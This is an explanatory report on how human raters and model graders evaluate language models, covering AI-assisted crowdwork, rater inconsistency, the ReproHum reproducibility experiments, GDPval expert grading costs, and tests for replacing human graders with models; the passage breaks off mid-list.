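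The best measurement of how often crowdworkers submit AI-assisted answers comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a language model to check whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer while the worker was doing the task. They found this in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate did not rise over that period.

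The true rate could be higher or lower. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure, but 76.5% also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. The result also covers only Prolific, and Xu and Malkin's figures suggest the choice of site matters a lot.

In a small evaluation, the average rate of AI use matters less than whether the team includes a heavy user. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. At that rate, a team of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one such worker. The people who ran the studies approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and broke a clear instruction not to use AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which are what most human evaluations of language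 models collect. Prolific's detection tool doesn't screen these answers because it covers only free text.

### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Even an attentive rater who doesn't use a chatbot may have no firm opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a range from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about the rater's values, to genuine preferences. The term "non-attitude" comes from Philip Converse's research on public opinion. He found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

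The researchers illustrated the range with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example, with the same person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands a score | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
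| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real but unsettled opinion | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63, 85 | 1 |

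The categories are useful, but the counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges predictably ended up there. A person who gives a greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next may find it adequate both times but be unsure what score an adequate greeting should get.

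*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some evidence that raters form preferences on the spot. Fifty crowdworkers chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. But they may have just trusted the page. Someone who misses the swap might still make their original choice if asked again, which is what matters for a rating.

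### The verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how often raters contradict themselves in PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built PluriHarms by having 100 crowdworkers each score the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such cases among 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

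These rates overstate the inconsistency. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two answers were not identical, so different scores may have been correct. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected one prompt to score higher in four of them. In 106 of the 240 cases, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers' closer analysis counts as consistent. They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. If differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third will exceed that threshold however careful the raters are.

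The better evidence comes from the three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Of the paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But raters on average scored one of these requests 15 points above the other, so many may not have considered them equivalent, although the one researcher who compared the prompts did.

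For their main result, the researchers measured inconsistency in another way, which used no repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm, and for each rater and theme calculated:

Inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for a random set of as many prompts scored by that rater

They then split the raters at the median. According to their summary, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

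The measure has a serious weakness, because prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose two people score five prompts about self-harm, from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions:

| | Scores | Mean | Variance | Inconsistency, if the expected variance is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 90 | 62.5 | 0.06 |
| Rater 2 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

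Both raters rank the prompts identically. Rater 2's scores differ more between prompts, but the filter treats this as inconsistency and keeps only rater 1, which raises the mean from 70 to 90. Something similar may have happened in the real data, where more consistent raters gave higher harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and harm score was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, but the same correlation could arise if strict raters mark everything on an alarming theme as harmful.

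The size of the effect also needs correcting. The 13.19 points are the difference between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half moves the overall mean by only half as much, about 6.6 points. To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, filtering out the inconsistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing panels only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published 18.6% probably counts the prompts on which the two halves disagree.

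Some of these verdicts would have changed under any split of the raters. Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, and if 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach different verdicts almost half the time. Drawing many panels averages out some of this randomness, but Li and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when they split the raters at random.

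Even a large number of flips would show only that the verdict depends on who rates, not that the filtered verdict is right. If the removed raters were careless, filtering corrected the result, but if they were careful and more tolerant, it made the result stricter than the raters as a whole wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces a better reward model. The usual accuracy check may not show whether it does, since a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a set of training comparisons at random.

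### Disagreement as information

Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement in PluriHarms as a sign of different values. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the prompts themselves, which limits how much any trait could explain, but noise and opinions that the questionnaire did not capture could still account for much of the rest.

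How a developer asks the question also matters. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students rate 720 items from Anthropic's early preference data, two students per item. Each student scored both answers separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better one and marked how much better it was.

Students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. This is evidence against the common view that raters agree more when they choose between two answers. Each student's choice matched the verdict implied by the scores they had given only 60% of the time, counting ties as a verdict. A developer who filtered out raters for such mismatches would discard a large share of attentive, trained people.

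The items that divided the students also differed between formats. The amount two students disagreed about an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount they disagreed about it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But two ratings are a very noisy measure of how contested an item is, so the measured correlation would be low even if the same items were contested in both formats.

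They also found that removing the 10–13% of items with the largest disagreements raised kappa to 0.70 for scores and 0.72 for choices, and they take this as a way to obtain high-quality data. Deleting disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. The deleted items may also include the requests on which users are most divided.

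Kraus and Kroll distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion. They recommend that developers resolve the mistakes but keep the full range of answers where judgments depend on the rater's own beliefs. A filter for such judgments is safest if it tests something other than opinion, as Kraus and Kroll's control question did. Developers can also leave ratings unfiltered, as Meta did with user data when it tried using heart reactions as a reward.

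### Choosing a filter after seeing the result

Each filter involves choices, such as how fast is too fast, and a developer who makes them after seeing the votes can change which model wins. In this invented example, six people each compare models A and B on 200 prompts:

| Rater | Votes for B | Median seconds per vote | Same verdict on repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 64 | 85% |
| 2 | 101 | 52 | 90% |
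| 3 | 97 | 71 | 80% |
| 4 | 93 | 48 | 85% |
| 5 | 137 | 19 | 80% |
| 6 | 65 | 57 | 60% |

Rater 5 is suspiciously fast and rater 6 is inconsistent, so there is a respectable reason to remove either one.

| Rule | Votes for B | Win rate of B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 600 of 1,200 | 50.0% | Neither |
| Remove raters under 30 seconds | 463 of 1,000 | 46.3% | A |
| Remove raters under 70% on repeats | 535 of 1,000 | 53.5% | B |
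| Apply both rules | 398 of 800 | 49.8% | Neither |

With 1,000 votes, a test that ignores who cast them finds a significant difference when the win rate is more than 3.1 percentage points from 50%. By that test, A would win under the time limit and B under the repeat rule. A team that hopes to release B could honestly end up with the repeat rule just by looking harder for faulty raters when the result is disappointing.

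Trying several filters also raises the chance of a false positive. If two models are equally good, a single test at the 5% level will show a significant difference one time in twenty. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 23%. The increase is smaller when the filters keep mostly the same raters, but each additional filter still adds to the risk.

Writing down the rule before anyone sees the votes prevents the developer from picking the filter that gives the preferred winner. The rule has to include the exact cut-off and what happens to a removed rater's other votes. A bad filter is still bad when chosen in advance. For example, a time limit that removes experienced raters will remove them whenever it was chosen. A filter based on agreement with the majority also remains a problem, because it relies on the same votes it is supposed to clean. If B had been slightly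 ahead in the example, such a filter would probably have removed rater 6 first and widened B's lead. Testing raters on separate items, with answers from neither model, avoids this. Publishing the win rate with and without the filter shows readers how much the result depends on it.

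## Repeating human evaluations: the ReproHum experiments

Publishing a win rate with and without a filter tests one choice in an evaluation. Testing all the choices together requires running the evaluation again with different raters. Google's translation study only simulated this by resampling existing ratings. ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in several countries, set out to use new raters to repeat published evaluations of programs that write text.

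### How few evaluations anyone could repeat

The project began with a search for suitable experiments, described in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched five years of papers from ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and the related journal TACL. They excluded papers without a new human evaluation, and a few whose evaluations required specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than $2,000 in rater payments. They then wrote to the remaining papers' authors.

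| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Matched the search for "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Contained an evaluation suitable for repetition | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All the necessary details were clear | 15 |

The letters were necessary because the papers left out so much. Of the 116 papers, 59 did not make clear how many raters took part, and 37 did not make clear what kind of people the raters were. The researchers estimated that they could have repeated fewer than 5% from public information alone. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, checked this estimate on 20 other papers drawn at random. Only one provided both the texts that raters judged and the form they filled in.

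Authors who replied but could not help had usually left a graduate position without keeping their files. Some worked in commercial research groups and could not share details for business reasons.

The project picked six experiments to repeat and found errors in five. In *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, Reiter (2023) adds that a partner later found a flaw in the sixth. One paper published figures that made systems look better or worse than their ratings did. In another experiment, a programming mistake left the items in a fixed order instead of shuffling them as intended. One team applied improvised attention checks to only some raters and kept the earlier work of those who failed. Reiter, who worked on the project, suspects that authors willing to answer questions are more careful than average, so papers whose authors did not respond may be worse.

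Belz and her colleagues gave up on repeating the experiments exactly. They corrected and standardised each design, then had two laboratories carry it out independently. Where details were still missing, both laboratories used the same agreed solution. To save money, each repetition covered a single question about the texts, such as how fluent they were, on a single dataset. The laboratories reported their results through ReproNLP, an annual exercise in repeating evaluations.

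### Measuring how closely two results agree

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares each repetition with the original in several ways, using a scheme from *QRA++* (Belz, 2025).

The main measure is a coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their mean. It includes a correction for small samples, since there are only two or three studies to compare:

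CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / mean

Here n is the number of studies and s* is the standard deviation of the scores, adjusted for small n. The calculation first shifts the scores so that the lowest possible score is zero. With two studies, CV* is almost exactly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean. For example, a system that wrote questions about children's stories scored 4.71 out of 5 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in a repetition. The scale starts at 1, so these become 3.71 and 2.85, a gap of 0.86 around a mean of 3.28, and CV* is about 26. The figure for the experiment is the average CV* over all systems.

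Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the repetitions collected so far, so "good" means good compared with other human evaluations.

They also calculate correlations between the two sets of system scores, and the share of system pairs ranked in the same order both times. Unlike stable ranking probability, this share counts every pair, including those whose original difference may have been due to chance. Two random rankings would agree on about half the pairs. With only three systems, they would agree on all three pairs one time in six, so "three of three upheld" is encouraging but weak evidence.

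The measures often disagree, as five of the experiments show. The last row comes from the previous year's exercise, described in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024).

| What raters judged | Raters per study | CV* | Pearson correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 6 of 6 |
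| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.85 | 0.99 | 3 of 3 |
| Preservation of meaning | 6 | 29.86 | 0.32 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual truth of definitions | 2 | 58.71 | −0.33 | 1 of 3 |
| Number of redundancies in a text | 2 | 149.72 | 0.99 | 11 of 15 |

### A success and two failures

In the experiment on informativeness, raters saw four summaries of the same text and marked the best and the worst. A system's score was the share of times it was marked best minus the share of times it was marked worst. The four systems scored 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 in the original, and 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 in the repetition. No other human evaluation in the ReproNLP exercises has had a lower CV*.

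The result is impressive, but the scale makes the CV* look even better. Scores run from −1 to 1, so the calculation adds 1 to each. Scores of 0.06 and 0.08 become 1.06 and 1.08, which differ by about 2%, while the original scores differ by more than a quarter of their mean. The correlation and the ranking don't depend on this shift, and they confirm that the repetition succeeded.

The experiment on factual accuracy went badly. Two raters read computer-written definitions of scientific terms and said whether each contained an error. They could look things up online. The table shows the percentage of definitions with errors, counted in two ways.

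| System | Both raters found an error: original | Repetition | At least one found an error: original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 38 | 78 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 52 | 78 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 86 | 78 |

The original raters saw a large difference between the systems, but the new raters saw hardly any. When one rater's objection was enough to count, the new raters' figure was exactly 78% for all three systems. Each study had two raters, so one who objects to nearly everything can produce such a result. Both studies used the same definitions, so their results must differ because of the raters or how the studies were run.

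In one experiment, raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well a rewritten sentence kept the meaning of the original. A system called Paraphrase came first of six in the original study, with 90 points, and last in the repetition, with 46. The original paper gave the scores only in a bar chart, so the team repeating the study had to count pixels to recover them.

Only six of the 15 pairs kept their order, fewer than chance would produce on average. Five of the nine failures involve Paraphrase. The other four involve systems that the original raters had placed within 1.5 points of each other, including an exact tie, and these differences are too small to expect a repetition to preserve. The more serious failure is Paraphrase's 44-point drop, which neither study explains. Even with that drop, the CV* of 29.86 falls within the medium band.

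### When the scores change but the ranking holds

For many purposes the ranking matters more than the scores. Two laboratories repeated the readability experiment, one in 2024 with a CV* of 4.79 and one in 2025 with a CV* of 25.85. Both ranked all the systems in the same order as the original experiment. The 2025 raters were harsher, giving every system 0.6 to 0.9 points less than the original raters had.

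The count of redundancies is a more extreme case. In each study, two raters counted repeated information in texts from six systems. The original raters were the paper's own authors. The new raters found about twice as much repetition in the two worst systems (156 instances against 79, and 84 against 41). For three other systems, the original count was zero and the new one was between 9 and 13. When one of two scores is zero, CV* is at its maximum of 199.4, whether the other is 1 or 1,000. These three systems therefore push the average towards its limit, although they had far fewer redundancies than the two worst systems in both studies.

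CV* can also understate a failure to replicate. In an evaluation of basketball reports, raters picked the best and worst texts. A template-based system came last for coherence, with −53 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but came first in one of the two repetitions, with 25. The system scores in that repetition correlated at −0.57 with the original scores. The CV* for all three studies was still only 21.12, because the shift adds 100 points to every score, which makes even a reversed ranking look like a moderate change.

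### What the successful experiments had in common

From 2023 to 2025 the project collected 26 sets of results, each with an original and one or two repetitions. Belz and colleagues looked in their 2025 report for properties that were associated with a low CV*.

The clearest pattern is that CV* tended to be lower with more raters, as the variance formula for a mean score predicts. CV* was below 23 in 13 of the 14 sets with at least seven raters. Of the 11 sets in which no study had more than six raters, only three were below 23, and all three came from the same paper.

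Relative judgments, in which raters compare systems directly, had an average CV* of 16.35, against 23.06 for scores given to one text at a time. This difference depends on two very poor results among the individual scores, and the median was slightly higher for relative judgments, at 20.5 against 18.2. Relative judgments were also more common in the larger studies. The two relative evaluations with small teams had a CV* of 28.16 and 33.89, while two in which many raters scored texts individually had 3.44 and 10.46. Four evaluations are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the number of raters matters more than the format.

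Results also seemed more repeatable when raters had few options to choose from, but the pattern is weak at best. Raters had at most three options in seven of the nine sets with a CV* below 11, and in 10 of the other 17.

Belz and colleagues report that combining all three properties worked every time, with CV* below 22 in all seven sets where a larger team made relative judgments of quality with few options. Judged by rankings, however, the combination failed in at least one repetition in three of the seven sets. In two of these, the coherence and conciseness of the basketball reports, one repetition contradicted the original. In the third, an evaluation of fluency, both repetitions upheld only two of four comparisons.

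These patterns come from a small sample, and the 26 sets are not independent. They come from 18 papers, and one paper, on basketball reports, supplied five of them. Some sets contain two studies and others three, which makes their CV* values hard to compare. The researchers did not assign designs at random, so an easier task or clearer instructions might explain part of any pattern. Belz and colleagues think that mentally demanding tasks produce less repeatable results.

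### Asking language models to settle a conflict

Sometimes two repetitions of the same experiment contradict each other. In 2020, researchers asked three raters to rank explanations of fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated the experiment and confirmed its main conclusions, finding all three pairs of systems in the same order. Another laboratory followed the same plan and confirmed the order of one pair. Both laboratories also recalculated the original averages from the surviving original ratings, but their results matched neither the published figures nor each other.

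In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried to break such ties by using language models as graders. They gave groups of three or four models the instructions written for the human raters, with each model standing in for one rater. They did this for the fact-checking study, the basketball reports and a study of meeting summaries. In nearly every comparison, the models' results agreed with the original study and one repetition but not with the other repetition.

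The evidence of an error in the repetition looks strongest for the meeting summaries. Scores from nine groups of models correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original scores, but at close to zero with those from the repetition that disagreed. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error in that repetition matched scores to the wrong texts. For the basketball reports, they suggest that somebody accidentally reversed the signs of the scores. If they are right, these failures are not evidence about the quality of the original evaluations.

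But the nine groups were different combinations of only six models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent groups. The high correlations also depend on the easy distinction between summaries written by people and those from the six systems under study. The original raters and all the models rated the human summaries far higher. Recalculating the correlations from the published averages without the human summaries gives values between 0.21 and 0.57, so the models reproduced the ranking of the six systems only loosely. A company choosing between two versions of a model needs to make this harder distinction between systems.

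In 2025 the project applied the method to three more conflicts, and Belz and colleagues consider two of them settled. In the experiment on factual truth, all the models agreed that there were errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' definitions, which supports the original study. The second conflict concerned only two systems, so the models' results were bound to agree with one study or the other unless the systems tied. The third conflict, over whether meaning was preserved, remains unresolved because the models' results agreed with the original on 10 of 15 pairs and with the repetition on nine.

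The side the models take may also be wrong. They may share a bias with one group of raters, such as a preference for fluent text, and the group they contradict may hold a genuine minority view. Huidrom and Belz argue that the models come closer to the opinion of the whole population because they learned from so much text, but their experiments don't test this. In another paper, *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (2025), they acknowledge that without human ratings to check against, it is hard to predict whether a model grader will work in a new setting.

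Collecting more human ratings can help explain why a repeated evaluation conflicts with the original. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024) investigated a fluency evaluation by recruiting a wider range of raters, asking the same people again later, and trying another definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had probably collected too few ratings and that its question was ambiguous. The two laboratories that repeated the study agreed more closely with each other than with the original results.

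### What carries over to chat models

Most of the systems in these experiments were summarisers, paraphrasers and similar programs from papers published between 2018 and 2022. The findings about raters should carry over to reward-trained chat models, since people who judge chatbot answers also differ in harshness and taste. A company that relies on two or three raters has little reason to expect that a different group of the same size would give the same result.

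In other respects, repeating an evaluation of a chat model should be harder. The laboratories showed their raters stored texts, so the systems' outputs could not change between studies. New answers from a chat model would differ from the old ones even if the company had changed nothing. Two versions of one assistant are also likely to be close in quality. Close pairs were the ones that swapped ranks in the experiment on preservation of meaning, even with the Paraphrase system excluded.

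An outsider who wanted to repeat a company's evaluation would first need the same model. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a survey of the weaknesses that researchers admit in their own papers, quotes one team's warning that its GPT-4 results may be hard to reproduce if the service changes. The survey found that researchers acknowledged a gap in documentation, code or experimental details in only 181 papers, or 1.13%. Most of the papers surveyed probably had no human evaluation, but the figure is still very low compared with ReproHum's finding that about 95% of human evaluations can't be repeated from public information. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues raise the same concern about proprietary models used as graders, so replacing human raters with a commercial model doesn't remove the problem.

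Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT is an example. Anyone can still run Llama 2, but only OpenAI can provide the 2023 version of ChatGPT needed to produce new answers for the comparison. If Meta's stored answers were available, new raters could judge those instead, but this would test only the ratings.

The prompts may be private as well. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on customer requests, which it can't publish as freely as questions written for a benchmark. Without them, an outsider has to choose other prompts and can't tell whether a different result comes from the prompts or the raters.

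Rater instructions would be easier to publish, but ReproHum's experience suggests that a short description is not enough. Even authors who filled in the project's detailed questionnaire often described their methods so generally that others could misread them. Belz and colleagues suggest having someone outside the team fill in the form and note where they get stuck. A company could run a similar check without publishing anything by giving a second team the stored answers and written instructions and asking it to repeat the evaluation without further help.

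## The cost of expert graders, and models used in their place

The ReproHum researchers left out evaluations that needed specialists. A company whose model drafts contracts or builds financial forecasts needs specialists to grade the output, because crowdworkers can't tell whether the work is sound. But specialists are slow and expensive, so many developers use language models as graders instead.

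### How professionals graded GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks for testing models on office work, drawn from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The published results cover 220 of the tasks.

Other experts from the same occupation graded the work. They read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional and the rest by models. Seven models each attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Each model therefore received nine gradings per task and 1,980 in total, which comes to nearly 14,000 for all seven. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect, since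 OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at the median US wage for the occupation. If every grading took that long, the 1,980 gradings of one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. Experts probably worked faster on tasks they had graded before, which would lower the bill, but people this experienced usually earn more than the median.

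Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Flipping a coin would give 50% on this measure. The automated grader exceeded that by 15.7 percentage points, about three quarters of the 20.8-point margin between experts and chance.

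Agreement was highest for the weakest models, where it is easy to achieve. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always picked the human's work would agree with most verdicts. The automated grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

Expert graders also provided information that a win rate leaves out. OpenAI had other experts re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 3% of their ratings, they judged the model's work catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis, and in 23% they judged it better after all.

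### What one comparison costs

A rough estimate needs only three inputs:

Cost = judgments needed × minutes per judgment / 60 × hourly pay

The sample-size formula for head-to-head votes gives 1,050 judgments to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power, and 6,600 to detect 52%. For experts, the table uses GDPval's figures of 109 minutes per judgment and about $47 an hour. For crowdworkers, it assumes three minutes and $15 an hour, or 75 cents per judgment. The budget example by Ghafouri and colleagues implies a similar 50 cents.

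The last two rows multiply the cost by four candidate models, ten languages and six releases a year, which makes 240 comparisons.

| | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | $0.75 | $86 |
| One comparison, true win rate 55% | $790 | $90,300 |
| One comparison, true win rate 52% | $4,950 | $567,600 |
| 240 comparisons, true win rate 55% | $189,000 | $21.7 million |
| 240 comparisons, true win rate 52% | $1.2 million | $136 million |

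An expert judgment costs about 115 times as much as a crowdworker's. Experts are paid about three times as much, but most of the difference arises because they take far longer over each judgment. Even at a win rate of 55%, the 240 expert comparisons would take 458,000 hours, or a year's work for 220 people. The company would also have to find enough people with the right skills, such as nurses who can grade in Korean.

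The estimate leaves out recruitment, training and platform fees, and it treats the judgments as independent. If a developer spread 1,050 judgments over GDPval's 220 public tasks, about five experts would grade each task, and their verdicts would be partly correlated.

A developer can save money by using human raters only for major versions, as Meta did with Llama 2. Most candidate models then get no expert evaluation, and model graders are meant to evaluate them instead.

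### GDPval without human graders

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, now scores models on the 220 public tasks without human graders, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For each comparison, it picks one of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) to judge which of two models did the task better. It randomises which work appears first and converts the verdicts into Bradley–Terry ratings. After an initial round, it concentrates on pairs with similar ratings, where a verdict provides the most information.

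This version compares models only with one another, so it can show which model is better but can no longer measure how close either comes to a professional.

Close competitors are also hard to rank when models do the grading. On the late 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1830. Each score has a 95% interval of about 26 points either way. If the errors are independent, the 36-point difference between the two models is uncertain by about 37 points either way, so the test can't separate first place from sixth.

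Other researchers use a single small model as the grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that three small models gave the same verdict on GDPval work 72.3–77.2% of the time. This is higher than the experts' 70.8%, but the two figures may count ties differently. The models may also agree because they share a bias, as with the models used to arbitrate between ReproHum's repetitions.

### Testing whether a model can replace a human grader

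No particular level of agreement proves that a model grader is good enough, because people don't fully agree either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each human rater in turn:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, how well the model's verdict matches those of the remaining people. The researcher does the same for the left-out person's verdict.
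3. The model's share is the proportion of items on which it matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does. The person's share is the reverse, and a draw counts for both.
4. A significance test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
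5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than the left-out expert on 12, worse on 20 and equally well on 68. The model then does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 88%, so the model trails by 0.08. With an allowance of 0.2, the model exceeds the lowered threshold by 0.12, or 2.1 standard errors, and counts as beating this expert. With an allowance of 0.1, it does not count as beating the expert. A model can therefore pass even if it grades somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the allowance is largest for experts, whose work may be where mistakes do the most harm. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance, ε, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset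 above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05.

The test covered six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. For ratings of summaries, models passed only when the prompt included worked examples. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

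The exception was MT-Bench, where graders compare chatbots' answers, as an assistant's developer would need them to. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. Noise may explain part of this failure, because each item had about two expert verdicts, so leaving out one expert usually left a single verdict to compare with.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people judge different items. The test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, a model passes if it raises disagreement by no more than 10%, with an allowance for sampling error. In tests of 18 newer models on 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%). This rose to 95 (47.3%) when the researchers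 counted each model's best prompt, but trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

The new test is hard to use for preferences between generated outputs, the judgments that matter most to an assistant's developer. On most datasets of these preferences, human agreement was below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, and in simulations even a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

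At GDPval's rates, having three experts judge 100 items would cost $25,800, less than a third of the price of one expert comparison at a 55% win rate. The developer could then use the approved grader for many candidates. But ten languages would need ten such tests, and a grader that passes on old answers may not judge a new model's answers equally well. Both tests also use human verdicts as the standard, so if people and the grader both favour long answers, this shared bias would improve the grader's result.

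### Why most alarms are false

A model grader can read far more conversations than human raters can, but when faults are rare, even an accurate grader raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose a grader flags 99% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 answers.

| Faulty answers | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
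|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. Its flags become less reliable only because there are fewer faults to find, while the number of sound answers it could misjudge stays about the same. The grader can still save work. With 100 faults among 100,000 answers, a person who takes three minutes per answer could check all the flags in 55 hours, whereas reading every answer would take 5,000 hours.

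*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts at MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use. The company runs 21 model graders, each checking for one fault, such as a factual error or unearned praise. The graders show analysts where the product may need changing, but they don't block messages. A separate system moderates 8 to 10 million student messages a month in real time, according to Anthropic, whose model it uses.

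Over six months, MagicSchool's model graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. The second model could be wrong too, but some of the reported failures were clearly false. When a vendor upgraded the model used to grade factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse.

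MagicSchool made three changes:

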